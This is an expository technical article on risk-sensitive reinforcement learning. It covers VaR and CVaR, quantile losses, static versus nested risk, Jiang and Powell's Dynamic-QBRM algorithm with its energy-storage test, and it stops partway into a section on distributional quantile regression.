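# Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning with quantile-based Bellman operators

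## Returns, Bellman backups, quantiles and tail averages

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its uses include games, robot control and content recommendation. Because the result of an action is often uncertain, the agent usually aims to maximize its average total reward.

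A policy with a good average outcome can still carry a small chance of disaster. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a driverless car that shortens its mean travel time by accepting a small probability of collision, and a treatment plan that improves expected outcomes but makes a minority of patients sicker. In risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, the agent maximises a summary of the uncertain total reward that reacts to bad outcomes, instead of the mean. This summary can be a low quantile or the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes, both of which banks use to measure the risk of a portfolio. Applying them to reinforcement learning takes some care, because many of its algorithms rely on the Bellman backup, a recursive computation that depends on special properties of averages.

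### Decision processes and returns

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent observes the state s, takes an action a, receives the reward r(s, a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

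One run of the process is an episode, and the return is the discounted sum of the rewards in it:

Z = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The return is random because the same behaviour can lead to different states on different runs.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy uses only the current state, while a history-dependent policy may use the whole episode so far. Godbout and Durand (2025) recall in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* that some Markov policy is always optimal for an agent that maximises the mean return, E[Z]. They add that this policy may still lead to catastrophe on some runs, because the mean gives terrible outcomes no weight beyond their probability.

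In the simplest case, an agent makes a single decision between two options. Option A gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.999 and −1000 otherwise. Option B always gives 8. The mean of A is 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 1000 = 8.99, so an agent that maximises the mean always chooses A and, on average, loses 1000 about once every thousand episodes.

### The ordinary Bellman backup

With many steps, adding up every possible episode quickly becomes impractical. The way around this is to compute values state by state. The value of a state under a policy π is the mean return from that state onward. The Q-function is finer: Q^π(s, a) is the mean return when the agent starts in s, takes action a, and follows π afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

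Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Q^π(s′, a′)],

where s′ is the random next state and a′ the action that π takes there. Two facts about averages make this true. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so the immediate reward separates from the future. And the average of the averages over next states, each weighted by its probability, is the overall average, so a single number per state and action carries all that the earlier steps need to know about the future.

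The right-hand side can be computed for any Q-function, even a wrong one, and the result is a new Q-function. This map from one Q-function to another is the Bellman operator, or Bellman backup. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a version with fixed-length episodes and no discounting. Each step then has its own Q-function, which is the backup of the next step's, so a single pass from the last step to the first computes them all.

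To find the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, the backup assumes the best action in the next state:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)].

The optimal Q-function is the table that T leaves unchanged, and an agent that has it can act optimally by picking the action with the highest entry in each state. Repeated backups converge to this table from any starting table. If two tables differ by at most d in every entry, their best next values differ by at most d, and so do the averages of those values. After discounting, the two backups differ by at most γd. An operator that shrinks distances in this way is called a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. With γ = 0.9, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 after 44 backups.

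### Learning the backup from samples

The expectation in the backup requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually does not know. Q-learning does without them. After each step the agent has one observed next state s′, and it forms the target y = r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′). The update, in the form that appears in *Learning to Undo* (2025), moves the old entry part of the way towards the target:

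Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + λ (y − Q(s, a)),

with a small step size λ.

This is a stochastic gradient step on a squared error. Take the loss ½(y − q)², where q stands for the entry Q(s, a), and hold the target fixed. The derivative with respect to q is −(y − q), and a step of size λ against it gives the update above. Over many visits the steps push q towards the value that minimises the average loss, E[½(y − q)²], and that value is the mean of the targets. The mean of the targets is in turn exactly (TQ)(s, a), since y differs from the expression inside the backup only in that chance has picked one next state. So a single sampled next state gives an unbiased target: it may be far off on any one occasion, but it is right on average. An agent that keeps taking option A sees targets of 10 and, very rarely, −1000. Neither is close to 8.99, yet with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on the entry is simply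 the running average of the targets, which tends to 8.99. (A separate bias arises when the table itself contains errors, because the maximum over a′ tends to pick out entries that are too high.)

The argument fails when the backup uses something other than a mean. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) encounter this problem in *Beyond Expectation* with exponential utility, an older way to express aversion to risk, which values a random X at (1/β) log E[exp(βX)] with a negative β. Because the expectation is inside a logarithm, averaging over sampled next states gives a biased answer. With one sample x, (1/β) log exp(βx) equals x, so averaging over many samples gives the mean and removes the aversion to risk. Quantiles have the same problem, since any quantile of a single number is that number. Learning a quantile therefore requires changing the loss as well as the target.

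### Value at risk and the quantile loss

For a random return X and a level α, the value at risk VaR_α(X) is the α-quantile of X. *Q-learning for Quantile MDPs* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the largest τ for which P(X < τ) ≤ α, so the return is at least VaR_α with probability at least 1 − α. Godbout and Durand instead use the smallest z for which P(X ≤ z) ≥ α. The two definitions differ only when the cumulative probability equals α throughout a gap between possible outcomes. Finance papers often state VaR for losses, where the dangerous tail is the upper one and the level is high, such as 0.95. For rewards, the lower tail is the dangerous one, so the level is low, such as 0.05.

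Option A has a 5% VaR of 10, because its return falls below 10 only once in a thousand times. Option B has a 5% VaR of 8. An agent that maximises the 5% VaR therefore prefers A, as does one that maximises the mean.

Quantiles have their own loss function. If q is the current estimate, x an observed outcome and δ = x − q the difference, the quantile loss is

ℓ_α(δ) = max(αδ, −(1 − α)δ).

At α = 0.05, the loss is 0.05 per unit of distance for an outcome X above the estimate q and 0.95 per unit for an outcome below it, so the estimate that minimizes expected loss is low in the distribution. Raising q slightly increases the loss by 1 − α per unit for outcomes below q and reduces it by α per unit for outcomes above q. In a continuous distribution, these effects balance in expectation when P(X < q) = α, so the best estimate is the α-quantile.

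The stochastic gradient step therefore raises q by λα when the outcome lies above q and lowers it by λ(1 − α) when the outcome lies below. Each step needs only one sample, as in Q-learning. The size of the step does not depend on how far the outcome is from q. A result of −1000 and a result just below q both lower the estimate by 0.95λ, which explains how a learner's estimate for option A can stay close to 10 no matter how many times it meets the disaster, as long as the disaster keeps occurring at this rate.

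When outcomes are discrete, the quantile loss can have more than one minimiser. For a coin that pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, every number from 0 to 1 minimises the loss at α = 0.5, but the VaR is 1 under the definition of Hau and colleagues. They warn that a learner that relies on the loss alone may therefore underestimate the VaR.

### The average over the tail

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, answers a different question: how good is the return on average in the worst α fraction of cases? It is the average of all the quantiles up to the level,

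CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫ VaR_u(X) du, with u running from 0 to α.

In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) arrive at the CVaR from a sample by sorting n observed results and averaging the lowest αn. They call it expected shortfall, with the sign reversed. At α = 1 the CVaR is the mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible outcome.

For option A, the worst 5% of the return distribution consists of the 0.1% chance of disaster and 4.9% of ordinary results. The 5% CVaR is therefore (0.001 × (−1000) + 0.049 × 10) / 0.05 = −10.2. Option B has a CVaR of 8, so an agent that maximises CVaR chooses B.

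Many papers describe CVaR as the mean of X given that X is at or below its VaR. This is correct for continuous distributions but badly wrong for option A. The VaR of A is 10 and A never pays more than 10, so the condition excludes nothing and the formula returns the plain mean, 8.99. Acerbi and Tasche treat this formula as a separate statistic, the tail conditional expectation, and show that it can average over more than the worst α of cases whenever a single outcome has positive probability. Such outcomes are common in reinforcement learning problems with discrete rewards.

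A more useful formula for algorithms goes back to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, who worked with portfolio losses. For rewards it reads

CVaR_α(X) = sup over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − X)₊] },

where (η − X)₊ is the shortfall of X below the threshold η, or zero if there is none, and "sup" is the highest value that any η attains. Raising η by one unit gains one unit in the first term and loses P(X < η)/α in the second. The gain outweighs the loss until the probability below η reaches α, so the best threshold is the VaR, and the search for the CVaR yields the VaR as a by-product. On option A the best η is 10, the expected shortfall below it is 0.001 × 1010 = 1.01, and 10 − 1.01/0.05 = −10.2.

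The formula also relates CVaR to the quantile loss. Since ℓ_α(δ) = αδ + (−δ)₊, the expected quantile loss at an estimate η is α times the difference between the mean of X and the expression in braces. The η that minimises the loss therefore also maximises the expression, and the minimum loss is α(E[X] − CVaR_α(X)).

For a fixed η, the expression is an ordinary mean, so a sample average estimates it without bias. Rockafellar and Uryasev used this to choose portfolios by replacing the expectation with an average over simulated returns and optimising the portfolio and the threshold together, which reduces to a linear program. The estimate is noisy, however, because at α = 0.05 each unit of shortfall is multiplied by 20. With η = 10, a single draw of option A contributes either 10 or −20,190 to an average with expected value −10.2. About nine in ten batches of 100 draws contain no disaster, and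 the estimated CVaR from such a batch is 10.

### CVaR as a worst case over probabilities

The same number has a second reading, its dual form. Let an adversary change the probabilities of the outcomes before the agent collects its mean. The adversary multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor ξ of its own choosing, under two restrictions: no factor may exceed 1/α, and the new probabilities must still add up to one. Then

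CVaR_α(X) = the minimum of E[ξX] over all such ξ.

At the 5% level, the adversary can multiply any outcome's probability by at most 20. Against option A, it raises the probability of disaster from 0.001 to 0.02 and lowers that of the good outcome to 0.98, so the mean is again 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1000 = −10.2. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) extends this form to sequential decisions, stated in terms of costs. An agent that maximises CVaR is therefore also protected against a model that understates the chance of bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1/α. It has no protection against a disaster that the model leaves out, because multiplying a probability of zero by any factor still gives zero.

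### A disaster rarer than the level

Of the three criteria, only CVaR ranks option B above option A. The disaster under A has a probability of one in a thousand, which is below the level of one in twenty, so VaR, a single point of the distribution, lies above the disaster. CVaR averages over the tail and therefore includes it. Option B is worth 8 under each measure at every level.

| Level α | VaR of option A | CVaR of option A |
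|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −1000 | −1000 |
| 0.01 | 10 | −91 |
| 0.05 | 10 | −10.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.98 |

VaR ranks A below B only at levels below 0.001, where A's VaR jumps from 10 to −1000. CVaR changes gradually and ranks B higher at every level up to about one half. The difference between the two measures grows as the disaster gets worse. If A's bad outcome were −1,000,000, its 5% CVaR would be about −19,990 and its mean about −990, so even the risk-neutral agent would reject it, but its 5% VaR would still be 10. An agent that maximises a quantile can in this respect be less cautious than one that maximises the mean, and choosing the quantile level requires some idea in advance of how rare the feared event is.

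### Coherence

The case against VaR in finance rests on a different fault. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a sensible measure should have. Acerbi and Tasche state them for risk, where a high number is bad. With the signs turned round, so that ρ(X) is the value of a random reward X, they are:

- if X is never negative, ρ(X) is not negative (monotonicity)
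- ρ(X + Y) ≥ ρ(X) + ρ(Y) (superadditivity; in terms of risk, subadditivity)
- ρ(hX) = hρ(X) for any positive number h (positive homogeneity)
- ρ(X + c) = ρ(X) + c for any constant c (translation invariance).

The second property is that pooling two risks never makes the total look worse than the sum of the parts, which reflects the benefit of diversification. VaR violates it. Suppose a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.96 and −1000 otherwise. Its 5% VaR is 10, because the chance of loss is only 4%. Two independent gambles have a 7.84% chance of at least one loss, so the 5% VaR of their sum is −990, although their separate VaRs add up to 20. The CVaR of one gamble is −798, and that of the pair is about −1022, which is better than twice −798, or −1596. CVaR always satisfies the property because, in its dual form, the adversary must apply one reweighting to the sum but can choose the worst reweighting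 for each part separately. Rockafellar and Uryasev's sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, confirms that CVaR remains coherent when outcomes are discrete.

Acerbi and Tasche say that VaR should not be called a risk measure at all. Godbout and Durand describe CVaR as a gold standard in banking regulation, but Hau and colleagues note that the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, kept VaR for one class of credit risk because it is easier to check against past data. The failure is also less damaging for a Bellman backup, because the contraction argument rests on only two conditions, and VaR satisfies both: higher future values never lower the result, and adding a constant to them adds the same constant to the result.

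### From one decision to many

The Bellman recursion does not carry over directly to quantiles. The quantile of a sum depends on whether the bad outcomes of its parts occur in the same episodes or in different ones, and the quantiles of the parts do not contain that information. The immediate reward and the 5% quantiles of the next states' returns therefore do not determine the 5% quantile of the return. The same is true of CVaR.

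The two established responses are static risk and nested risk. Static risk applies the measure ρ once, to the whole return: ρ(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …). Nested risk applies ρ at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of what follows: ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …))). The two are equal when ρ is the mean but generally differ when ρ is VaR or CVaR. Simply replacing the squared error in Q-learning with the quantile loss produces nested risk, because the target already contains the agent's stored quantile for the next state.

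According to *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025), static risk is attractive because people can interpret it. For example, a 5% CVaR of the return is the average return over the worst 5% of episodes. But under static risk, the best action may depend on the reward the agent has already collected. Hau and colleagues point out that for VaR, every optimal policy is history-dependent in some problems, so a search among Markov policies cannot find one. Exact methods for static risk therefore add a variable to the state, such as the reward so far or the current risk level.

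Nested risk keeps the original state and a Bellman-like recursion. It is also time-consistent, meaning that if two plans give the same reward today and the first looks at least as good from tomorrow on, then the first looks at least as good today. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) cites a theorem that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure must have this nested form, so a static tail criterion is time-consistent only in special cases. However, the value of nested risk is hard to interpret and, as Muni and colleagues observe, need not describe the lower tail of the total return. Policies that maximise it are often more conservative than their designers intended.

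## A quantile risk measure applied at every step: Dynamic-QBRM

Under nested risk, the Bellman backup keeps its usual form but uses a risk measure instead of the mean. Jiang and Powell (2017) built a learning algorithm on this recursion in *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures*. The algorithm, Dynamic-QBRM (QBRM is short for "quantile-based risk measure"), covers VaR, CVaR and mixtures of the two with the mean. Episodes have a fixed number of steps, rewards are undiscounted, and the agent keeps a table with one value for each state, action and time step. Larger problems need an approximation, such as one with linear features, instead of the table.

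### Why time consistency leads to nesting

The recursion is based on a theorem that Andrzej Ruszczyński proved in 2010. Suppose that at each time t, given what it knows so far, the agent assigns a value to every stream of present and future rewards Rₜ, Rₜ₊₁, and so on. Suppose also that a stream of zeros has value zero, higher rewards never lower the value, and a reward the agent already knows adds its own amount to the value of the rest. If these valuations are also time-consistent, they must be nested.

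The argument is short. Let c be the value that the agent will assign, at time t + 1, to the rewards from then on. At time t this c is still random. Compare the original stream with a second one that pays Rₜ now, c at the next step and nothing afterwards. At time t + 1 the two streams have the same value whatever has happened, and they pay the same today, so time consistency requires them to have the same value at time t. The later rewards therefore affect today's value only through c. If ρₜ(c) is the value at time t of receiving c at the next step and nothing else, the whole stream is worth Rₜ + ρₜ(c). Applying the same argument to c, and so on to the last step, gives

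Rₜ + ρₜ(Rₜ₊₁ + ρₜ₊₁(Rₜ₊₂ + …)).

*Equivalence Between Time Consistency and Nested Formula* (2017) derives a nested formula from a more general definition of time consistency. Under Ruszczyński's additional assumptions, the formula becomes the sum of today's reward and a one-step risk measure.

A Bellman recursion needs one more restriction, because ρₜ could still depend on everything that has happened so far. Ruszczyński considered Markov risk measures, for which only the current state matters. Fan and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems*, admitted that this construction had "appeared somewhat arbitrary" and derived it from more basic principles. For such measures the optimal values satisfy

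Qₜ(s, a) = ρ(r + max over a′ of Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)),

where the reward r may itself be random and the values after the last step are zero. Choosing the action with the highest entry in each state gives an optimal policy, and this policy is Markov.

Ruszczyński stated the theorem for coherent measures, but Jiang and Powell observe that the crucial step of the proof uses only monotonicity. The agent can pick the best continuation separately in each next state because improving one continuation never lowers the overall value. This does not require superadditivity, so the recursion also holds for VaR.

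Shapiro and Li (2026) note in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* that, even with a time-consistent risk measure, an optimal policy can be time-inconsistent if the one-step measures are not strictly monotone, that is, if some outcomes can improve without changing the measure's value. VaR is one such measure. If one next state has a probability of 0.04 and all the others have the same, higher value, the 5% VaR equals that higher value whatever the agent does in the unlikely state. A policy that behaves terribly there therefore still counts as optimal at the start. An agent that solves the recursion in every state will choose a sensible action there too, but it has no reason to avoid reaching that state.

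### Risk measures made of quantiles

Jiang and Powell define a quantile-based risk measure as the mean of a function of the random outcome and some of its own quantiles:

ρ(X) = E[Φ(X, q₁(X), …, qₘ(X))].

Here qᵢ(X) is the quantile of X at level αᵢ, and Φ is a fixed function that makes ρ monotone, translation invariant and positively homogeneous. With Φ(x, q) = q the measure is VaR. With Φ(x, q) = q − (q − x)₊/α it is CVaR, because this is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression evaluated at its optimal threshold, the quantile. An agent that cares about both the average and the tail can use the mixture (1 − κ)E[X] + κ CVaR_α(X), with a weight κ between 0 and 1. The definition also allows measures between VaR and CVaR, which Jiang and Powell suggest for practitioners who think VaR misses large losses but find CVaR too conservative.

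This definition avoids the problem that a quantile of a single sample is just that sample. Given the quantiles, ρ is an ordinary mean, so one sampled transition gives an unbiased estimate of it. The agent can therefore learn the quantiles first, each with its own stochastic gradient steps, and then average Φ as Q-learning averages its targets.

*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* describes another way to do this for CVaR. The agent chooses the threshold η together with the action, and the table stores a value for each pair (a, η). For a fixed η the backup is again a mean, and maximising over η recovers the CVaR. This adds a continuous dimension to the action set, whereas Dynamic-QBRM stores one additional number per quantile for each table entry.

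The choice between VaR and CVaR in the backup also depends on how far the agent can trust its data. Shapiro and Li consider a distribution in which a small fraction ε of the probability moves to a single distant value, as might happen with faulty measurements. The mean and the CVaR can then change by any amount, however small ε is, while the VaR changes little as long as ε is below α. VaR is robust because it does not depend on how extreme the outcomes beyond its quantile are, which also means it can miss a rare disaster. Shapiro and Li suggest considering VaR when statistical robustness matters, though they acknowledge that other authors see the sensitivity of CVaR as an advantage because it reflects large losses.

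### One pass of the algorithm

In each iteration, the agent goes through one episode from the first step to the last. At time t, in state s and with action a, it does the following:

1. It draws a transition and forms the target y = r + max over a′ of Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) from the current table.
2. It moves the estimate u of each quantile. If y lies above u, then u rises by λ. Otherwise u falls by λ(1/α − 1).
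3. It draws a second transition from the same state and action, forms a target y′ in the same way, and computes v = Φ(y′, u₁, …, uₘ) with the quantile estimates from before step 2.
4. It moves the table entry part of the way towards this number: Qₜ(s, a) ← Qₜ(s, a) + μ(v − Qₜ(s, a)).
5. It chooses the next state and action. Usually these are the simulated next state and the action that looks best there, but with some probability the agent picks a pair at random.

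The step sizes λ and μ shrink over time. After steps 2 and 4, the agent projects each estimate onto a fixed interval, meaning it replaces any estimate outside the interval with the nearest endpoint.

The second step is the gradient step for the quantile loss, divided by α. At α = 0.05 with λ = 0.1, a target above the quantile estimate raises the estimate by 0.1, and a target below lowers it by 1.9. The third step can produce values of much larger magnitude. If the quantile estimate is 2 and the second target is −3, the shortfall is 5 and the CVaR version of Φ gives 2 − 20 × 5 = −98. If the second target is above 2, Φ gives 2.

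These updates differ from ordinary quantile estimation because the target contains the agent's own estimate of the future. Early in training that estimate is wrong, so the agent learns the quantile of the wrong distribution, and the errors accumulate from the last time step back to the first.

### What the convergence theorems assume

Jiang and Powell prove that the table converges to the optimal values with probability one under several conditions, some of which are standard for this kind of algorithm. The step sizes for each entry must add up to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, the agent must keep visiting every state–action pair, rewards must have bounded second moments, and the projection intervals must contain the true values. Φ must also be Lipschitz continuous, meaning its output changes by at most a constant L times the change in its inputs. For CVaR, L is 1 + 1/α.

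The restrictive condition is that the reward plus the optimal value of the next state must have a continuous, strictly increasing cumulative distribution function with a bounded slope. The quantile is then unique, and a small error in the next state's value changes the probability below the threshold only slightly. Because the table has finitely many states, the optimal value of the next state can take only finitely many values, so the continuity has to come from the immediate reward. The reward provides it if part of the reward has a density and does not depend on the next state, as with random travel costs in a shortest-path problem. A gamble that pays exactly 10 or −1000 fails the condition, and so does a task whose only reward is 1 for success. Jiang and Powell say that small extensions of the algorithm would cover the general case, but they do not carry them out.

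The proof works backwards from the last step. There is no future to estimate there, so the quantiles and values converge by standard theory. At the step before, the targets contain an error from the last step's table, and this error vanishes as that table converges. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step.

To prove a rate of convergence, Jiang and Powell also assume that the density is positive throughout the projection intervals, which they concede is hard to check in practice. With step sizes proportional to 1/n, the expected squared error after n iterations is then of order 1/n, so making the typical error ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many iterations.

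The order of the rate leaves out a large constant. In the proof, the bound at each time step is at least 4L²/ε² times the bound at the next step, where ε is the minimum probability of visiting any state–action pair. For the 1% CVaR, L is 101, so the bound grows by a factor of about 40,000/ε² with each step back through the episode. Actual errors may be far smaller than these bounds, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how many episodes a learner needs.

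### Drawing bad outcomes more often

With CVaR at the 1% level, only about one target in a hundred falls below the quantile, and its shortfall is multiplied by 100. The value estimate jumps at each such draw and drifts back in between. Jiang and Powell address this with importance sampling, where a simulator draws from a different distribution that produces the important outcomes more often. To keep the average correct, the method multiplies each result by the ratio of its true probability to its sampling probability.

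For option A from the previous section, with its one-in-a-thousand disaster, a single draw contributes either 10 or −20,190 to the estimate of the 5% CVaR. If the simulator produces the disaster half the time, the corrected contributions are 10 × 0.999/0.5 = 19.98 and −20,190 × 0.001/0.5 = −40.38. Their average is still −10.2, but each draw is now only about 30 away from it.

The best distribution to draw from has a density proportional to the true density times the absolute value of Φ. The agent cannot compute this density in advance because Φ depends on the quantiles and values it is trying to learn. Jiang and Powell's risk-directed sampling therefore learns the sampling density alongside them. The algorithm samples from a weighted mixture of basis densities supplied by the user, with separate weights for each time step, state and action. After each draw, it adjusts the weights to bring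 the mixture closer, in squared error, to the current estimate of the ideal density. The algorithm takes separate samples for the value and quantile updates, so it can use the mixture for the value update and still draw from the true distribution for the quantile update.

The proven rate remains 1/n, and the weights converge to the best fit that the basis densities allow. The method needs the true density of the random inputs to compute the correction, so it does not work with recorded data alone or with a simulator that the user cannot control. It also cannot find a disaster that the simulator does not model.

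### Bidding with an energy store

Jiang and Powell tested the algorithm on an energy store that trades on the electricity market and also serves as a backup supply. The store holds up to six units and trades over 12 time steps. At each step the agent submits a buying price and a selling price, both in multiples of 50 up to 500. The store buys a unit when the market price falls below the buying price and sells one when the market price rises above the selling price. Market prices follow a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution, with a mean that moves between 50 and 150 and a variance of 3,000.

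The danger is that someone needs the backup when the store is low. The probability of a penalty at each step is 0.1 if the store is empty, 0.05 with one unit and 0.001 with five or six. A normally distributed random variable determines whether the penalty occurs and how large it is. Each unit below zero brings a penalty of 500, and each unit above zero brings a reward of 5. This variable also gives the reward the continuous distribution that the theorems require. The agent maximises a nested mixture of the mean and the 1% CVaR, with a weight κ between 0.4 and 0.6 on the CVaR.

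For risk-directed sampling, the basis was the true distribution and nine normal distributions on a grid of prices and backup conditions. After 500 iterations, in a state with an empty store, a large share of the mixture's samples already came from the region where penalties occur. At the last step in that state, with bids of 150 and 300 and κ = 0.5, the correct value is about −387. The estimate came close to this value after about 2,500 visits with risk-directed sampling, but without it the estimate did not settle until the end of the run.

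To score the resulting policies, Jiang and Powell drew 50,000 random inputs for each time step and solved the recursion backwards on this sample. They scored this solution as 100% and a policy that considers only the next reward as 0%. Risk-directed sampling gave better policies at all five weights κ between 0.4 and 0.6, especially in the early iterations. Its advantage shrank as κ fell, and at 0.3 or below the two versions were hard to distinguish.

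Five million iterations took 810 to 831 minutes of computing time without risk-directed sampling and 926 to 990 minutes with it, an increase of 12% to 21%. The backward solution took 2,058 to 2,164 minutes, so the learner needed less than half the time on a problem small enough to solve directly. This is a single stylised problem, though, and the scores measure the nested objective, not how often the store failed as a backup. Jiang and Powell report more practical measures in an online companion, where they describe the policies' behaviour as intuitively appealing.

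### Nested values and the risk of the total

A high score on the nested objective does not guarantee a low risk for the total return. Suppose an episode has two steps, the agent loses 1 at each step independently with probability 0.04, and the level α is 0.05.

At either step alone, the chance of a loss is below 5%, so the VaR is 0, and the nested VaR is 0 + 0 = 0. But the chance of at least one loss over both steps is 1 − 0.96² = 0.0784, which is above 5%, so the static VaR is −1. With more steps, the nested VaR stays at 0 even though the chance of at least one loss keeps rising and passes 50% at 17 steps.

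Nested CVaR errs in the other direction, overstating the risk. At one step, the worst 5% of outcomes consist of the 4% chance of losing 1 and 1% of harmless results, so the CVaR is −0.8. Over two steps, the nested CVaR is twice that, −1.6. The agent loses 2 in total with probability 0.0016, and the remaining 0.0484 of the worst 5% is episodes with a single loss, so the static CVaR of the total is −(0.0016 × 2 + 0.0484 × 1)/0.05 = −1.03. After 17 steps, the nested value is −13.6 and the static value is about −2.7.

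The dual form of CVaR explains the gap. Under static CVaR, the adversary may multiply the probability of any whole episode by at most 20. Under nested CVaR, it may multiply the probability of each step's outcome by up to 20, so the agent in effect prepares for bad luck at every step of the same episode. The adversary can then multiply the probability of two losses in a row by 400, from 0.0016 to 0.64.

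Nested VaR can also be too pessimistic, and nested CVaR can be too optimistic. If the two rewards are independent and standard normal, both nested values are too low, because good and bad luck partly cancel in the total but not in the nested calculation. For a case where nested CVaR is too high, suppose an agent has a 2% chance of entering a trap where it loses 1 for certain, and otherwise loses 1 with probability 0.03. The ordinary state has a CVaR of −0.6, so the nested value is −(0.02 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.6)/0.05 = −0.76. The static CVaR is lower, at −0.99, because 4.94% of all episodes end in a loss.

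| Rewards (α = 0.05) | Static VaR | Nested VaR | Static CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent losses of 1, probability 0.04 each | −1 | 0 | −1.03 | −1.6 |
| Two independent standard normal rewards | −2.33 | −3.29 | −2.92 | −4.13 |
| A 2% chance of a trap, otherwise a 3% chance of losing 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.99 | −0.76 |

Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian point out in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that applying a risk measure at every step may overestimate or underestimate the risk it assigns to the total. They also show how to make the nested value err in a known direction. Using the mean instead of the risk measure at one of the steps never overstates the risk, and using the worst case at the last step never understates it. For the two independent losses, these changes give CVaR-based values of −0.84 and −1.8, on either side of the static −1.03. Computing how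 close such bounds are is intractable in general, although CVaR is one of the easier cases.

No choice of one-step measures removes the discrepancy altogether. According to Shapiro and Li, one-step measures that are coherent and depend only on the distribution of outcomes can exactly reproduce only two static measures, the mean and the worst case.

### Time consistency against interpretability

The main argument for nesting is that an agent with a static objective may abandon its own plans. Rudloff, Street and Valladão, in *Time consistency and risk averse dynamic decision models*, call a policy time-consistent if the agent will carry out the decisions it now plans for the future. Suppose that with probability 0.05 an agent loses 2000 and must then choose between option A, which has a mean payoff of 8.99 but a 5% CVaR of −10.2, and option B, which always pays 8. Otherwise the episode ends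 with a return of 0. At the start, the worst 5% of episodes are exactly those with the loss, so the static CVaR depends on the mean payoff of the choice, and the agent plans to take A. After the loss, the agent applies the 5% CVaR to what remains and takes B. Under nested CVaR, it plans to take B from the beginning.

Such reversals look irrational, and they prevent the agent from solving the problem one step at a time. Nesting avoids both difficulties without enlarging the state. Time consistency is a weaker recommendation than it seems, though, because whether a policy is time-consistent depends on the measure the agent applies at each later step. Shapiro and Li prove that one can construct later measures that make a policy time-consistent whenever no other policy uniformly beats it. These measures depend on the policy and on more than the distribution of outcomes, so they are hardly a natural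 way to express a preference, but their existence means that consistency alone rules out very few policies.

The objection to nesting is that the resulting value has no clear meaning. Unlike a static CVaR, a nested value of −1.6 does not describe any group of episodes. Managers also told Iancu and colleagues that they feared "overly conservative" assessments. Their paper gives nested VaR as an example, since it takes extreme quantiles of other extreme quantiles. But nested VaR is not always overly conservative, since it shows no risk in the two-step example.

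People often use the nested objective to generate policies and then judge them by other criteria. Jiang and Powell (2016) list several cases from energy and finance in *Practicality of Nested Risk Measures for Dynamic Electric Vehicle Charging*. Brazil's national grid operator plans its hydroelectric and thermal generation each month with a nested mixture of mean and CVaR. The study of this system evaluates policies by their expected cost and the expected amount of energy that consumers do not receive. Another study of hydroelectric scheduling measures how often reservoirs fall below a minimum level.

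This approach makes sense only if a more cautious nested objective also reduces the risk that people care about. Jiang and Powell examine whether it does for a charging station that can wait for cheaper electricity but must compensate a customer who returns to a car without enough charge. They derive conditions under which a higher weight on the nested CVaR lowers the practical risk, and they propose a way to estimate the practical results for a range of weights after solving the problem for only a few. They say operators usually skip this analysis and instead solve the problem for a handful of weights and keep a policy whose simulated results look acceptable.

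## Learning the whole return distribution by quantile regression

The full return distributions of the next states determine the static VaR or CVaR of the total return, but the risk values of those states alone do not. Distributional reinforcement learning therefore estimates the whole distribution of the return in each state, and the agent can compute any risk measure from it.

### Backing up a distribution

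Fix a policy and let Z(s) be the random return from state s. The distributional Bellman equation is

Z(s) = r + γZ(s′),

where the equals sign means that the two sides have the same distribution. The distributional Bellman operator applies the right-hand side to any table with one distribution per state. It multiplies the returns of each possible next state by γ, adds the reward, and mixes the resulting distributions in proportion to their probabilities.

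In the earlier example of an agent that may enter a trap, the backup mixes the return distributions of the trap and the ordinary state into one distribution with a loss probability of 4.94%. The 5% CVaR of this distribution is the static value of −0.99, not the nested value of −0.76. For a fixed policy, the distributional backup therefore gives the exact static risk without adding anything to the state. However, a computer cannot store an arbitrary distribution, and the agent still has to find a good policy.

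### Keeping m quantiles

In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) replace each distribution with m equally weighted points. The i-th point is the quantile at level τᵢ = (2i − 1)/(2m), the midpoint of the i-th of m equal slices of probability. With four points, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Midpoints are the best choice because they give the median of each slice, which has the smallest average distance to the outcomes in that slice.

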